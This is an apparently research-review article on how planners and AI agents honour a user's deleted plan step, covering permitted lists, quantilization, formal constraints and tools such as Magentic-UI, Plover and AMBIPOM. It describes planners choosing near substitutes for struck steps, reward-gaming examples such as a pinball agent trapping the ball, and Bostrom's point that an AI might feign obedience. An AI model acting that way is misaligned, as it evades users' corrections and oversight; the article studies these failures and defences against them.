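In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky prefers that designers restrict an AI to categories of strategies and goals they have approved, rather than let it consider every option except those on a forbidden list. These categories should be conservative, so that unusual cases fall outside them.

A permitted list rules out options that nobody thought of, which a forbidden list leaves available. If the manager had approved only A, C, D and E, the planner could not have used B′ or any later variant. When a permitted list omits something, the company usually loses a useful step, whereas an omission from a forbidden list can let a harmful one through.

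That drawback can be serious, since people often use a planner to find options they would have missed. In the regulator's case, the planner could not use B′, the better repair, until somebody approved it. The people who write the list also still have to describe its entries well, because an entry that is too broad can permit plans they would have rejected. If the manager approved "changes to staffing levels" with D in mind, the planner could use B″, because leaving a single operator on the telephones is a change to staffing levels.

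### Quantilization

A permitted list treats every approved option alike, whether people use it daily or almost never. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a graded alternative called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a system that starts from a distribution of actions its designers trust, such as one that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. The system ranks these actions by expected utility, or how well it expects them to achieve its objective, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

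Drawing only from the top fraction q of the trusted distribution multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/q. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the system drew from the whole distribution, even if the objective leaves out the harm.

Suppose the company has records of 1,000 revisions that managers made by hand. Two of them left customers unable to phone, at a cost of 500 thousand each, and the others did no harm. A revision drawn at random has an expected harm of 1 thousand. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 ranks the revisions by saving and draws at random from the top 100. In the worst case, both harmful revisions are in the top 100, so the chance of drawing one is 2 per cent and the expected harm is 10 thousand, ten times that of drawing from all 1,000. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer draws from the top ten, and the expected harm can reach 100 thousand.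 A planner that always takes the highest saving may choose a harmful revision every time, causing 500 thousand in harm each time.

For human edits, a quantilizer's choice depends largely on how managers made the trusted revisions. If one in ten of those revisions used a near substitute for the struck step, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could select a near substitute every time. This is quite likely, because near substitutes tend to save a lot and so rank near the top.

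MIRI acknowledged that the method depends heavily on the choice of distribution and that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when the system chooses repeatedly. A planner that replans after each edit chooses repeatedly. With q = 0.1, it can make any one choice up to ten times as likely as it would be under the trusted distribution. If it draws afresh in each of three rounds, it can make a particular combination of three choices up to 1,000 times as likely. The tenfold limit still holds for harm caused by a single choice, but not for harm that only the combination produces.

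Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines when the guarantee applies. He divides a system's true performance into the reward its designers wrote down and a hidden part they left out. If the hidden part lowers performance by at most h on average in human demonstrations, it lowers a quantilizer's performance by at most h/q. In a post, *when to use quantilization*, Carey gives the intuition that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

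This guarantee requires a limit on how much better an action can be than it looks. Without that limit, actions can be harmless on average even though some do great harm, because others do equally great good. The top fraction may contain the harmful actions without the beneficial ones. Carey proves that in this case only straightforward imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee. If instead there is a limit on how much worse an action can be than it looks, but none on how much better, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than quantilization.

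Carey also tested the method in three simple computer environments, each with a flawed reward. A car that was supposed to drive to a finish line was rewarded for being far to the right, and the optimizer parked it on the right-hand hill. A simulated hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and the optimizer made it fall over. In a pinball game, the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. Quantilizers trained on human play did better at the intended task than the optimizer in all three environments.

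Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 performed substantially better than the imitator, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers were somewhat worse. Of the three tasks, the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The experiments are reasonable evidence against optimizing a flawed reward, but much weaker evidence that quantilizing is worth the trouble when imitation is available.

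*Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies this last point to models that generate text or plans. It argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it draws from to the extent that it is more powerful. A quantilizer also takes a lot of computation to run, since a simple version with q = 0.01 would have to generate and score about 100 plans for each one it used.

### Understanding why someone struck a step

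These remedies may seem unnecessary for a system that understands ordinary language. Another reader of Armstrong's post imagined a grandfather who shouts at a child for breaking a white vase while sweeping the shop. The child does not conclude that it is fine to break other things, and the reader saw no reason why an AI of human ability would take the correction more literally. Likewise, almost anyone who saw the manager strike "close the telephone helpline" would have doubts about proposing to cut it to one hour a week.

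*The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* quotes a sceptic who makes the general form of this objection. She considers it a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than humans in every respect but lacks the common sense to understand why they made a request. The post replies that goals guide actions and are different from knowledge, so a machine can understand a request without wanting to fulfil it. Bostrom had already given this answer in 2014. He grants, in a passage that Danaher quotes for the IEET, that an AI might well understand what its programmers meant. But if its final goal is to make people happy, their meaning matters to it only as a means to that goal, and it might use what it knows to appear obedient.

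A small change to the helpline example shows the difference without any deception. Suppose the company adds a language model that reads each edit and correctly writes on the plan that the manager probably struck B because customers need to phone. The planner still counts steps and savings, so it still returns B′. The note affects the plan only if somebody turns it into a constraint or makes it part of the objective.

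This answer shows that understanding is not enough, but not that a system which understands will ignore what it knows. A designer could make the editor's intention the system's goal. Danaher mentions critics, including Richard Loosemore, who think the worry about literal-minded AI assumes a design that nobody has to use. Russell proposes one alternative, in which the machine starts out uncertain about what people prefer and treats their behaviour as evidence. Such a machine would treat a strike as information about the objective as well as a limit on its options. The nearest unblocked strategy would then lose its advantage whenever the likely reason for the strike also applied to that strategy.

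Language-model agents fit neither picture neatly. They usually receive the goal and the correction in the same ordinary language, and they do not necessarily search for the highest score on a fixed formula. Researchers have to observe their behaviour to find out whether they act on the apparent reason for an edit or only on its wording.

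## Forbidding an action in a formal planner

Somebody has to translate a correction such as "not this" into a formal planner's notation, so nobody has to guess how the planner will interpret it. The translation may rule out one exact plan, one action, or a condition that many actions could bring about, and this determines what the planner can do next.

### Turning a question into a restriction

People often question a step in a plan before they remove it. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions. In 75 of these, the most common type, participants asked why the plan used an action rather than leaving it out. In another 35, they asked why it used one action rather than another.

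To answer such a question, their system turns it into a constraint, adds the constraint to the planning problem and runs the same planner again. The user sees the old and new plans side by side and can then question either. Every solution to the restricted problem also solves the original one, so a restriction can only remove plans. The restriction is hypothetical, since the user may decide that the first plan was right, whereas striking an action from the plan would make the restriction permanent.

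The planner needs no new abilities, because the system builds each constraint out of ordinary facts, preconditions, effects and goals:

- To forbid an action, the system adds the fact "this action has not been done". The fact is true at the start, the action makes it false, and the goal requires it to be true at the end. Nothing can restore the fact, so a plan that uses the action fails.
- To require an action, the system adds the fact "this action has been done" to the goal. Only the required action makes it true.
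- To change an order, the system forbids both of the original actions and adds a copy of each. The copy that must come later has a precondition that only the earlier copy can make true.

In the running example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, deliver two pallets in about 20 minutes. After Tom has prepared the shelves, it drives from shelf 1 to shelf 2 to get out of Jerry's way, though this reason isn't obvious. If the user forbids that drive, the new plan takes 23.5 minutes because Tom blocks Jerry's way to shelf 1 and has to deliver the second pallet itself.

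Other restrictions in the same example produce plans that satisfy only the wording. When the user wants Jerry to deliver the second pallet before the first, the planner has Tom deliver the first one instead. An edit that adds a step can have a loophole too. When the user requires Tom to prepare shelf 4, which neither delivery needs, Tom prepares it and the robots then follow much the same plan as before. Krarup and colleagues tried a stricter version, in which preparing the shelf had to contribute to a delivery through a chain of effects, but the planner had Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and pick it up again.

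Krarup and colleagues tested the method on 840 restricted problems, made by applying randomly generated questions to 12 problems from planning competitions. The restrictions usually added little planning time, and the median increase was under 4 seconds for each of the 12 problems. The planner found no solution to 86 of the 840 within the time limit, which was usually three minutes. Forbidding an action caused the most failures, 30 in 120 problems. Twenty of these came from the two smallest problems about scheduling a space station crew, where the planner failed every time an action was forbidden. One of the original plans had only 12 actions, so a randomly chosen action may well have been indispensable. But the planner did not prove any of the 86 problems unsolvable, and some may only have needed more time.

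On the harder problems, a restriction often led to a better plan. Restrictions only remove plans, so in these cases the planner's first plan was not the best available. With 12 restrictions in place at once, the planner still solved 20 out of 30 problems within five minutes.

Twenty volunteers then used the system to explore the warehouse plan. The ten who saw the two plans with their differences highlighted were more satisfied with the explanations than the ten who saw only the plans, though some wanted a reason for each change. These ratings do not measure whether the new plans avoided what the volunteers had objected to.

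### Forbidding one plan at a time

The narrowest way to interpret "not this" is to forbid the exact plan on the screen. Top-k planners, which look for the k best plans, can work this way. *A Novel Iterative Approach to Top-k Planning* (Katz, Sohrabi and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which a planner finds the best plan, rewrites the problem so that this exact sequence of actions no longer counts as a solution, and solves it again. The rewritten problem includes a marker that changes once the actions depart from the forbidden sequence, and the goal requires the marker to have changed, so even a trivial departure is enough.

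An invented delivery example shows what this means for someone who rejects a plan. A company must take two parcels, P and Q, from its depot to a hospital. It has a red van and a blue van at the depot, and either can carry both parcels. Loading or unloading a parcel takes 1 minute. The drive takes 10 minutes along School Lane, which passes a school, or 25 minutes on the ring road. The planner can also insert a one-minute wait, which changes nothing. It looks for the plan with the smallest sum of step times.

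The planner's draft loads P and then Q into the red van, sends it along School Lane, and unloads P and then Q. This takes 14 minutes. The dispatcher rejects the draft because she doesn't want vans outside the school while children are arriving.

If the planner forbids only that sequence, it can return the same plan with Q loaded before P. With two loading orders, two unloading orders and two vans, eight plans take 14 minutes. Once the dispatcher has rejected them all, the planner adds a wait. A five-step plan has six places for a wait, so she faces another 48 plans that take 15 minutes. The fastest plan that uses the ring road takes 29 minutes. At least 310,080 plans are faster than that, counting only those that change the van, change the loading or unloading order, or add up to 14 waits to the draft.

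Real planning problems have the same difficulty. *Top-Quality Planning* (Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea, 2020) gives an example in which trucks and a plane move four packages between two cities. It has 6,602,112 optimal plans of 20 actions each, all reorderings of two plans that differ only in which of two trucks collects the packages in one city. Faster software would get through this list sooner but wouldn't make it more useful. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) uses SymK, which it describes as the state of the art in top-k planning, but SymK also looks for the k best plans.

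Top-quality planning finds every plan up to a cost limit, whereas top-k planning finds a fixed number of plans. It can also use one plan to represent a group of equivalent plans. The unordered version treats two plans as equivalent if they contain the same actions the same number of times. Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea justify this by arguing that order matters little in some applications, such as inferring someone's goal from observed actions. People using top-k planners for this had to request far more plans than they wanted and then discard the reorderings.

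The 2020 method forbids a group of reorderings at once by counting how often each action occurs. Compared with a method based on a top-k planner, it found all the optimal plans for 41 per cent more problems, and all plans within 20 per cent of the lowest cost for 69 per cent more.

In the delivery example, this reduces the 310,080 plans to 30, one for each van and each number of waits from 0 to 14. Plans with waits remain because each contains an action that the draft does not. If plans can contain loops, there can be infinitely many of them, as *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) points out. *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (2024) therefore also covers a "subset" version, which can leave out a plan if a smaller plan reaches the goal with only some of the same actions, and a "loopless" version, which leaves out plans that return to an earlier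 state. Either version removes the plans with waits.

Under the subset version, only four plans rank ahead of the ring road. The red van takes both parcels, the blue van takes both, or each van takes one, in either of two ways. All four use School Lane. They are equivalent to the dispatcher, but a rule about order and unnecessary steps doesn't group them together. *Some Orders Are Important* (2024) allows some orders to matter and others not, and suggests that future work might group plans that use "different instances of essentially the same action". Such a rule could group the two vans, but somebody would have to decide that the choice of van didn't matter.

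Asking for a very different plan would not reliably help either. *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans* (Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues, 2007) compares plans by their actions, by the states they pass through, or by which actions supply the facts that other actions need. In one of its examples, two plans share only one of their three actions but pass through identical states. In the delivery example, switching to the blue van changes every action, as switching trucks did in Babli and colleagues' example, but the blue van still passes the school. Such cases may not be typical, because in the paper's tests on logistics problems, plans with different actions usually differed in their states too.

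### Forbidding a condition

The dispatcher could instead use Krarup and colleagues' method to forbid the action "drive the red van along School Lane". The planner then sends the blue van along School Lane, again in 14 minutes. Since she wants to keep vans away from the school, she has to forbid another action. The new plan would be a good repair if her only objection were that the red van is too wide for the lane.

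A ban on the condition itself avoids this. Gerevini and Long's PDDL3 has trajectory constraints for this purpose, which apply to the states that a plan passes through. Suppose the model contains the fact `van-passed-school`, which becomes true when any van drives along School Lane. The dispatcher can add this constraint:

`(always (not (van-passed-school)))`

An "always" constraint requires its condition to be true in every state of the plan. With this constraint, the planner has to use the ring road, and the delivery takes 29 minutes.

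This constraint rules out every way in the model to reach the forbidden condition. The fact is false at the start and only an action can make it true, so the planner has to avoid every action with that effect, whichever van the action uses and whether or not the dispatcher knew about it. If the company buys a green van, the constraint will cover it too, provided that the model gives its drive along School Lane the same effect.

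Banning an action works in much the same way as banning a condition. In Krarup and colleagues' method, the ban on an action protects the fact "this action has not been done", which only that action can change. A ban on a condition protects a fact that many actions may be able to change.

The constraint also has to be strong. A soft constraint with a 10-minute penalty would still let the van drive past the school, because School Lane saves 15 minutes.

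### When the model is incomplete or wrong

The helpline planner had no fact for whether customers could get through, and many delivery models would likewise have no term for passing the school. They would record each van's location and each road's travel time, but not what lies along the road, so the dispatcher could not write this constraint. Krarup and colleagues' method has the same limit, since it requires the user and the planner to share names for actions, facts and objects.

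Krarup and colleagues suggest that users can work around a term missing from the model by adding several restrictions. For example, a user may think that a pallet spent too long in transit, but the model has no way to limit the time between two actions. The user can keep adding constraints that bring the two actions closer together. They also point out that, for any valid plan, some series of restrictions will rule out all the others. This is most useful to someone who already has that plan in mind. The dispatcher knows what she wants to prevent but may not know which plans prevent it, so she would again have to forbid one substitute after another.

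The model can also have a term for the outcome without any state recording it. Suppose the model has the fact "a van is outside the school" but treats the drive from depot to hospital as a single step. The van is at the depot in one state and at the hospital in the next, so no state has it outside the school, and a ban on that fact would still permit driving along School Lane.

Wrong effects are harder to notice. Suppose the company adds an action to the model for handing both parcels to a contractor, which takes 20 minutes in total. The contractor's drivers use School Lane, but the action's only recorded effect is that the parcels reach the hospital. With the ban in place, the planner chooses the contractor, because 20 minutes is less than 29 and `van-passed-school` stays false. Checking the plan would not reveal the mistake if the check used the same model, as it does in Krarup and colleagues'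 system. If the model instead wrongly included passing the school as an effect of taking the ring road, the planner would reject that harmless route too.

### Finding out which constraints conflict

Each new constraint leaves the planner with fewer possible plans, and eventually there may be none. Krarup and colleagues' 2021 system then shows the user only that it has found no plan, without explaining why. The user can go back to an earlier plan or try a different constraint.

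Suppose the dispatcher now has four constraints:

- **School:** no van passes the school.
- **Time:** the steps take no more than 20 minutes in total.
- **Own vans:** the company does not use the contractor.
- **Pharmacy:** one of the company's vans calls at a pharmacy on the ring road.

No plan satisfies all four of the dispatcher's constraints. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) builds on a framework by Eifler and colleagues that finds every minimal unsolvable goal subset, a set of requirements that no plan can meet together, although a plan could meet the rest if any one were dropped. The dispatcher's constraints contain two such sets. Time conflicts with pharmacy, because the ring road alone takes 25 minutes. School, time and own vans cannot all be met, because only School Lane and the contractor are fast enough.

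The framework can handle constraints on how a plan reaches its goal as well as on the state it ends in. One constraint in the paper's example is that the red truck does not use the road between a cafe and a packing station. Like the dispatcher's ban on the red van, this does not restrict other vehicles.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which uses a language model to present such explanations, also defines minimal correction sets. These are sets of requirements that the user could drop to make the problem solvable, with nothing dropped unnecessarily. A correction set has to include at least one member of every conflict. The dispatcher has three:

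| What the dispatcher gives up | What the planner can then do | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Send a company van by the ring road | 29 |
| School and pharmacy | Send a company van along School Lane | 14 |
| Own vans and pharmacy | Use the contractor | 20 |

The planner should leave this choice to her. If it dropped as few constraints as possible, it would drop the time limit, which could be unacceptable if the parcels contain urgent medicine. If it chose the fastest delivery, it would drop the ban on passing the school, which was her reason for editing the plan.

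*RADAR-X* (2020) offers a similar choice to users who suggest actions for a plan. When no plan can include all the suggestions, it can show users a conflicting set and ask them to remove one action, or show them the largest sets that would still work. It finds these sets by searching through subsets of the suggestions. Four suggestions have 16 subsets, but 12 have 4,096, and the planner may have to prove for many of them that no plan exists. If it runs out of time on a subset and treats that as proof, it could report a conflict where there is none.

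Knowing which constraints conflict doesn't explain why they conflict. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) starts from a simplified version of the problem that has a solution, identifies facts that every solution must make true along the way, and can then point to one that the user's advice makes impossible to reach. People seem to explain such things by mentally removing a detail of the problem. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people why a constraint made a plan slower or impossible, and found that the participants used simplifications of this kind. For instance, if a truck has to take a longer route because it is too heavy for a bridge, removing the weight limit makes the delay disappear. An explanation like this could give the dispatcher another option. If roadworks account for 15 of the ring road's 25 minutes,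 she could keep all four constraints and send the parcels once the roadworks are over.

All these explanations depend on the same model as the plan. The table lists using the contractor as a way to keep the ban on passing the school, but the contractor's drivers use School Lane. If the dispatcher chooses that option, she gives up two of her other constraints and a van still passes the school.

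## Tools that let users edit an agent's plan

A formal planner applies a ban in every search because the ban is part of the problem it solves. In a language-model agent, a model chooses which web page to open or what code to run, and the plan is usually text. Deleting a step from that text changes what the agent does next. Whether the deletion still constrains the agent after it replans depends on the model's input when it writes the new plan.

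### Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files for a user. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes how a lead model, the Orchestrator, drafts a plan and assigns each step to one of several agents. Each step has a title, details in ordinary language and the name of the agent responsible. The user sees the same list of steps that the Orchestrator works from.

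Users can rewrite, add, delete or reorder the plan's steps directly, or describe a change in the chat box. In both cases, the Orchestrator model uses the edited plan and any comments to write an updated plan, then shows it to the user again. This repeats until the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept".

Accepting the plan determines which steps the Orchestrator will follow, but not exactly what the agents will do. An agent can take several actions within one step and change its approach without consulting the Orchestrator. Mozannar and colleagues often found that agents did more than the step described.

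While the agents work, the Orchestrator keeps a progress ledger. In each round it records whether the current step is complete, which agent should act next and whether the plan needs replacing. If it does, the Orchestrator writes a new plan and asks the user to approve it. On WebGames, a set of 53 browser puzzles, Magentic-UI replanned in 52.9 per cent of tasks when it ran without a user.

The published procedure gives the replanning function three inputs: the original task, the plan up to the current point, and the ledger. None of these lists the steps the user deleted, and the paper does not describe a separate record of them. The system saves the conversation in a database, but the paper does not say whether the Orchestrator consults earlier edits when it replans. Deleting a step therefore removes it from the plan, but nothing in the procedure stops a later replan from proposing it again.

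One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen. A user wants a charger for a Surface laptop, and a reasonable draft would look for one on Amazon. The user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger, so they change the step to use that site. If the charger is out of stock there, the Orchestrator still has to buy one and needs another way to do it. It might infer from the remaining text that the user wanted an official seller, or it might suggest Amazon or a similar marketplace.

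The user can refuse that plan, but the browser agent might also try another shop within the existing step, without any new plan to approve. A separate setting offers some protection by letting users list the websites the agent may visit freely. The agent must ask before it visits any other. If the list contained only Microsoft's site, the agent would have to ask before opening Amazon, whichever step it was on. The paper does not describe any link between this list and the plan editor, so the user would have to set up the restriction separately.

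Magentic-UI also checks individual actions. It always asks for approval before some actions, such as uploading a file, and never before others, such as scrolling. For the rest, a second model judges whether the action is irreversible or potentially harmful. That model is not instructed to check whether the user has already removed the action from the plan. A search on Amazon is harmless by these criteria, so it would probably go ahead, although the agent would need approval to pay.

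Edits may also fail to carry over to later tasks. After a task, the user can ask the system to save a plan based on what happened. The model that writes this plan reads the user's messages, so it may take a correction into account. But it is instructed to write the most efficient plan and to prefer fewer steps, much like the helpline planner, and it is not instructed to leave out steps the user rejected. Mozannar and colleagues say that this form of memory does not cover users' preferences.

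Twelve people tried the system in hour-long sessions. Each supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a spreadsheet, and comparing the prices of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. Seven edited plans before execution, mostly to add personal preferences. Four said the system followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it did not integrate their changes. One of the three thought the system already had a fixed idea of what to do and was not flexible when they added an option. The paper does not report how many of the lost changes were deletions, or whether any deleted step came back.

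The researchers also tested Magentic-UI with simulated users on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools such as a web browser. Working alone, it completed 30.3 per cent. With a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each task, it completed 51.9 per cent. But this user also answered questions during the task and supplied the final answer when the system failed to give one, which happened in 18 per cent of tasks. The result suggests that help from a well-informed user is valuable, but it does not show how much of the gain came from changing the plan.

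### Plover

Plover operates computer programs through screenshots, mouse movements and keystrokes. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (*PLOVER*, 2026) designed it for long tasks in which an agent makes a mistake halfway and the user wants to correct it without losing the work already done. They write the plan at time *t* as a pair, *P*ₜ = (*C*ₜ, *U*ₜ), where *C*ₜ contains the completed steps and *U*ₜ the pending ones. Every revision must satisfy *C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ, so it can change only the pending steps.

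A revision can be a local edit that changes one step, a regional patch that changes a short sequence, or a full replan that restructures the remaining workflow. If a menu has moved, a local edit can send the agent to the right place. If the agent has to export a file in a different format, a regional patch might change the export step and the two that follow. Venkatesan and colleagues prefer the smallest change consistent with the correction. As in formal plan repair, this preference can favour a near substitute, since replacing Amazon with another marketplace takes only a local edit.

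The rule about completed steps does not protect a strike, because users strike steps that the agent has not yet carried out, and the model may rewrite that part of the plan. Plover does give its planner more evidence of the strike than Magentic-UI's published procedure does. It saves each approved version of the plan and passes the plan's history to the planner along with the user's instructions. A model could compare two versions and detect that the Amazon step had been removed, but the paper does not say that the model must keep it out.

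After each revision, a panel called "Derived Constraints" displays a short summary of what the agent has inferred the user wants. In the charger example, it might read "buy only from an official seller", which would let the user check whether the agent had inferred the right reason for the edit. This looks closer to a lasting rule, but the paper describes the panel as a summary and does not say that later plans have to satisfy it, so it may not constrain them.

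Plover can also propose a revision without being asked if it gets stuck, which it detects when it keeps repeating the same actions and its recent screenshots hardly change. It marks the step as failed and suggests a recovery step, with a brief reason. The prompt includes an instruction to change tactics but nothing about steps that the user has removed from the plan. An agent stuck on Microsoft's site could therefore propose the obvious alternative of going back to Amazon, though the user would see the proposal and could reject it.

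Venkatesan and colleagues tested Plover on 38 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reportedly failed. Plover, which uses the same model, fully completed 12 of them by itself. The first author then supervised another attempt at the other 26, correcting the agent through text, marks on screenshots or changes to the plan. Of these, 17 succeeded fully and 6 partially, with an average of 2.04 interventions per task. The interventions included direct plan edits in 6 of the 26 tasks.

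The researchers acknowledge that this is a favourable test, because the person making the corrections knew the system well. They also did not rerun the tasks without supervision, so some might have gone better on a second attempt anyway. More importantly for strikes, the corrections dealt with mistakes such as clicking the wrong element or repeating a useless action, and the agent and its supervisor were working towards the same result. The test does not show what happens when the user does not want a step that would work.

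### AMBIPOM

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a tool that draws a plan as a graph. Each box is a task for one of four agents, which specialize in code, mathematics, search and common sense. Arrows show which tasks need the results of others. Users can change the graph themselves or ask a language model to revise it.

If a user deletes a box, the program removes it without involving the model. This makes direct edits more predictable than in Magentic-UI, where the Orchestrator writes an updated plan after each edit. The user may still have to repair tasks that depended on the deleted one.

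Model-written revisions can be global or targeted. In a global replan, the model receives the current plan and the user's new comment and rewrites the whole plan. In a targeted replan, the user selects part of the graph, and the model receives only that part and the inputs and outputs that connect it to the rest. He, Kim and colleagues leave out the conversation history and the full plan because irrelevant details can lead the model to break the required format.

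Neither method includes a list of the steps the user has deleted. Suppose the user deletes a search on Amazon and later asks the model to compare more prices. The current plan doesn't show that the user removed an Amazon search, so the model may add one back to carry out the request. In a targeted replan, it can restore the step only within the selected part of the graph. The interface shows which boxes each revision has added or removed and has an undo button, so an attentive user can reverse the change.

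| Kind of replan | What the model receives | What it must leave unchanged | What could keep a struck step out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI | The task, the plan so far and the progress ledger | No rule protects pending steps | The user refuses the new plan |
| Plover | Instructions, plan history and sometimes a marked screenshot | Completed steps | The model heeds the history, or the user refuses the proposal |
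| AMBIPOM, global | The current plan and a new comment | Nothing | The user notices the change and reverses it |
| AMBIPOM, targeted | The selected part, its connections and a new comment | Everything outside the selected part | The user notices the change and reverses it |

For AMBIPOM's benchmark, the researchers damaged 200 correct plans in various ways to make 1,150 faulty ones, each with an instruction for repairing it. Targeted replans left every step outside the selected part unchanged, as the design guarantees. Global replans left between 97.3 and 100 per cent of those steps unchanged, depending on the type of repair.

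The targeted replans were much less likely to work than the global ones. On the arithmetic problems, global replans gave the right answer 84.0 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent for targeted ones. When the repair required adding a missing step, the figures were 86.0 per cent for global replans and 12.8 per cent for targeted ones. Giving the model the full plan for reference, while still letting it change only the selected part, raised the targeted average to 65.7 per cent.

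A third method asked the model for a list of edits that the program could apply to the graph, such as adding one box and connecting it to another. This also left all other steps unchanged, but only 197 of 250 lists were valid, and 55.3 per cent of the resulting plans were right. Errors in early edits could spoil later ones.

None of the seven types of repair was a simple deletion, and each test involved only one instruction. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model makes a requested change while leaving the rest alone, but not whether the model would undo that change the next time it replanned.

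Thirteen people from an industry research laboratory also used AMBIPOM and a simpler version to correct faulty plans, answering four questions with each. Their plans were slightly better with the simpler version, which offered only global replans and basic graph edits, but targeted replans reduced the number of exchanges with the model. Participants often asked the model for a broad change and then finished by hand. They found global replans easy to request but risky, and compared them to rolling dice.

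### When a new plan departs from a person's plan

Replanning can help an agent make progress but move its plan further from the one a person would have written. In a 2026 study of web agents, the agents completed more of their subgoals after replanning, but the share of natural-language plans that perfectly matched human reference plans fell from 60.6 to 56.1 per cent over the same tasks.

These results are compatible because agreement with a reference plan depends on the steps in the agent's plan, while subgoal completion depends on what the agent achieves. For example, suppose the reference plan for buying a charger is to open the shop's site, use its search box, check that the charger fits the laptop and add it to the basket. The agent's first plan is identical, but the search box does not work, so the agent completes only the first subgoal. It then replans, finds the product page through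 a search engine and completes the last two. The new plan matches the reference less well, but the agent has now completed three of the four subgoals instead of one.

A fall in agreement therefore does not prove that the new plans were worse. The person who wrote the reference plan may have had no objection to a search engine, or may not have thought of one. A rise in completed subgoals does not show that the new plans were acceptable either. If a user had removed Amazon from the plan and the agent found the charger there anyway, the user would not consider this progress, but it would still raise a score based only on whether a compatible charger was in a basket.

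Venkatesan and colleagues found a related gap in Plover. They recorded 25 sequences of actions through automated exploration, had a model describe the task that each seemed to perform, and compared Plover's plans for those tasks with the original sequences. On average, 97 per cent of the steps in the plans were executable, but the plans covered only 62 per cent of the original phases, and their agreement on order was 0.41 out of 1. A plan can therefore be full of workable steps and still differ considerably from the sequence it was meant to reconstruct. Nobody had chosen the original sequences, however, so these differences are weak evidence of what a user would mind.

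A study measuring whether replanning preserved a user's edit would need to record which step the user deleted and why, and then check later plans for that step and for close substitutes.

### Whether users notice

Magentic-UI and Plover let users reject a new plan, but this keeps a deleted step out only if they notice that it has returned. Six people who tried an early version of Plover had trouble following revisions. One mistook a proposed new plan for additions to the current one, and another found that the labels marking changes were sometimes inaccurate. Two found it mentally demanding to go through the steps one by one. Venkatesan and colleagues redesigned the interface in response, but did not report a user study of the new version.

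Repeated approval also has drawbacks. Three participants in the Magentic-UI study found it excessive to have to approve a revised plan after requesting the change themselves. In the AMBIPOM study, participants checked intermediate results carefully at first, but as they tired, they accepted plausible answers without checking them. Users might therefore pay less attention to a step they had deleted if it returned in the fifth revision than they did when it appeared in the first draft.

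*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the largest of these user studies, tested whether involving people in planning improves plans and helps them judge when to trust an agent. Its 248 participants worked with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed. The six simulated tasks were exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The four conditions differed in whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could check and correct each action.

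Participants who could edit the plan could add, delete, rewrite and split steps. Deleting a step also deleted its substeps. The assistant then followed the finished plan without rewriting it, so a deleted step could not return through replanning.

The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 for how well it covered the task and its details. They called a participant's trust "calibrated" if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one with a lower rating. Editing did not improve calibration, though the researchers had expected it to do so by making people more critical. People often trusted plans that looked plausible but were wrong. Taking part in planning and execution also increased their mental effort and lowered their confidence in their decisions.

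User involvement could help people repair a faulty plan or correct an error during execution, but in some tasks it made the plan worse. Three of the six tasks began with correct plans, which participants could only make worse. People in a pilot study had also considered those three tasks less risky, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of a good initial plan from that of low risk.

The ratings are also limited as evidence about strikes because they compare a plan with the written task, which the researchers chose. If a participant deleted a step because they personally objected to it, the plan could receive a lower rating while suiting them better. The study gives good reason to doubt that editing a plan makes people better judges of it, but it does not show that their edits were mistakes from their own point of view.

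## Revising travel itineraries

Travel planning is a convenient place to measure how much of a plan survives a revision, because flights, hotels and visits are easy to list and count. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, a benchmark from September 2026, compares three ways of revising a trip after a traveller has accepted it and a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable. It involves no real travellers or bookings. Its trips come from *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark with 212,530 fictional but consistent records of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities, so a program can check whether an itinerary would work.

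### Counting changes to a trip

The benchmark divides an itinerary into slots: a flight for each route, a hotel and a rental car for each city, and a city and a set of attractions for each day. A hypothetical three-day trip to Lisbon would have ten slots: two flights, one hotel, one car, and a city and a set of attractions for each of the three days.

Two measures compare the accepted itinerary, P, with the revised one, P′. The edit count, d(P, P′), is the number of changes to the trip. Preservation is the percentage of P's slots that are unchanged in P′. If only the Lisbon hotel changes, the edit count is 1 and preservation is 90 per cent. The plan distance that Fox and colleagues used would be 2, because it counts the old hotel's removal and the new one's addition separately.

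The edit count and preservation can diverge because all of a day's attractions share one slot. The edit count for that slot is the number of attractions removed or the number added, whichever is larger. Replacing two of Tuesday's three attractions therefore counts as two edits but changes only one slot, so preservation is still 90 per cent.

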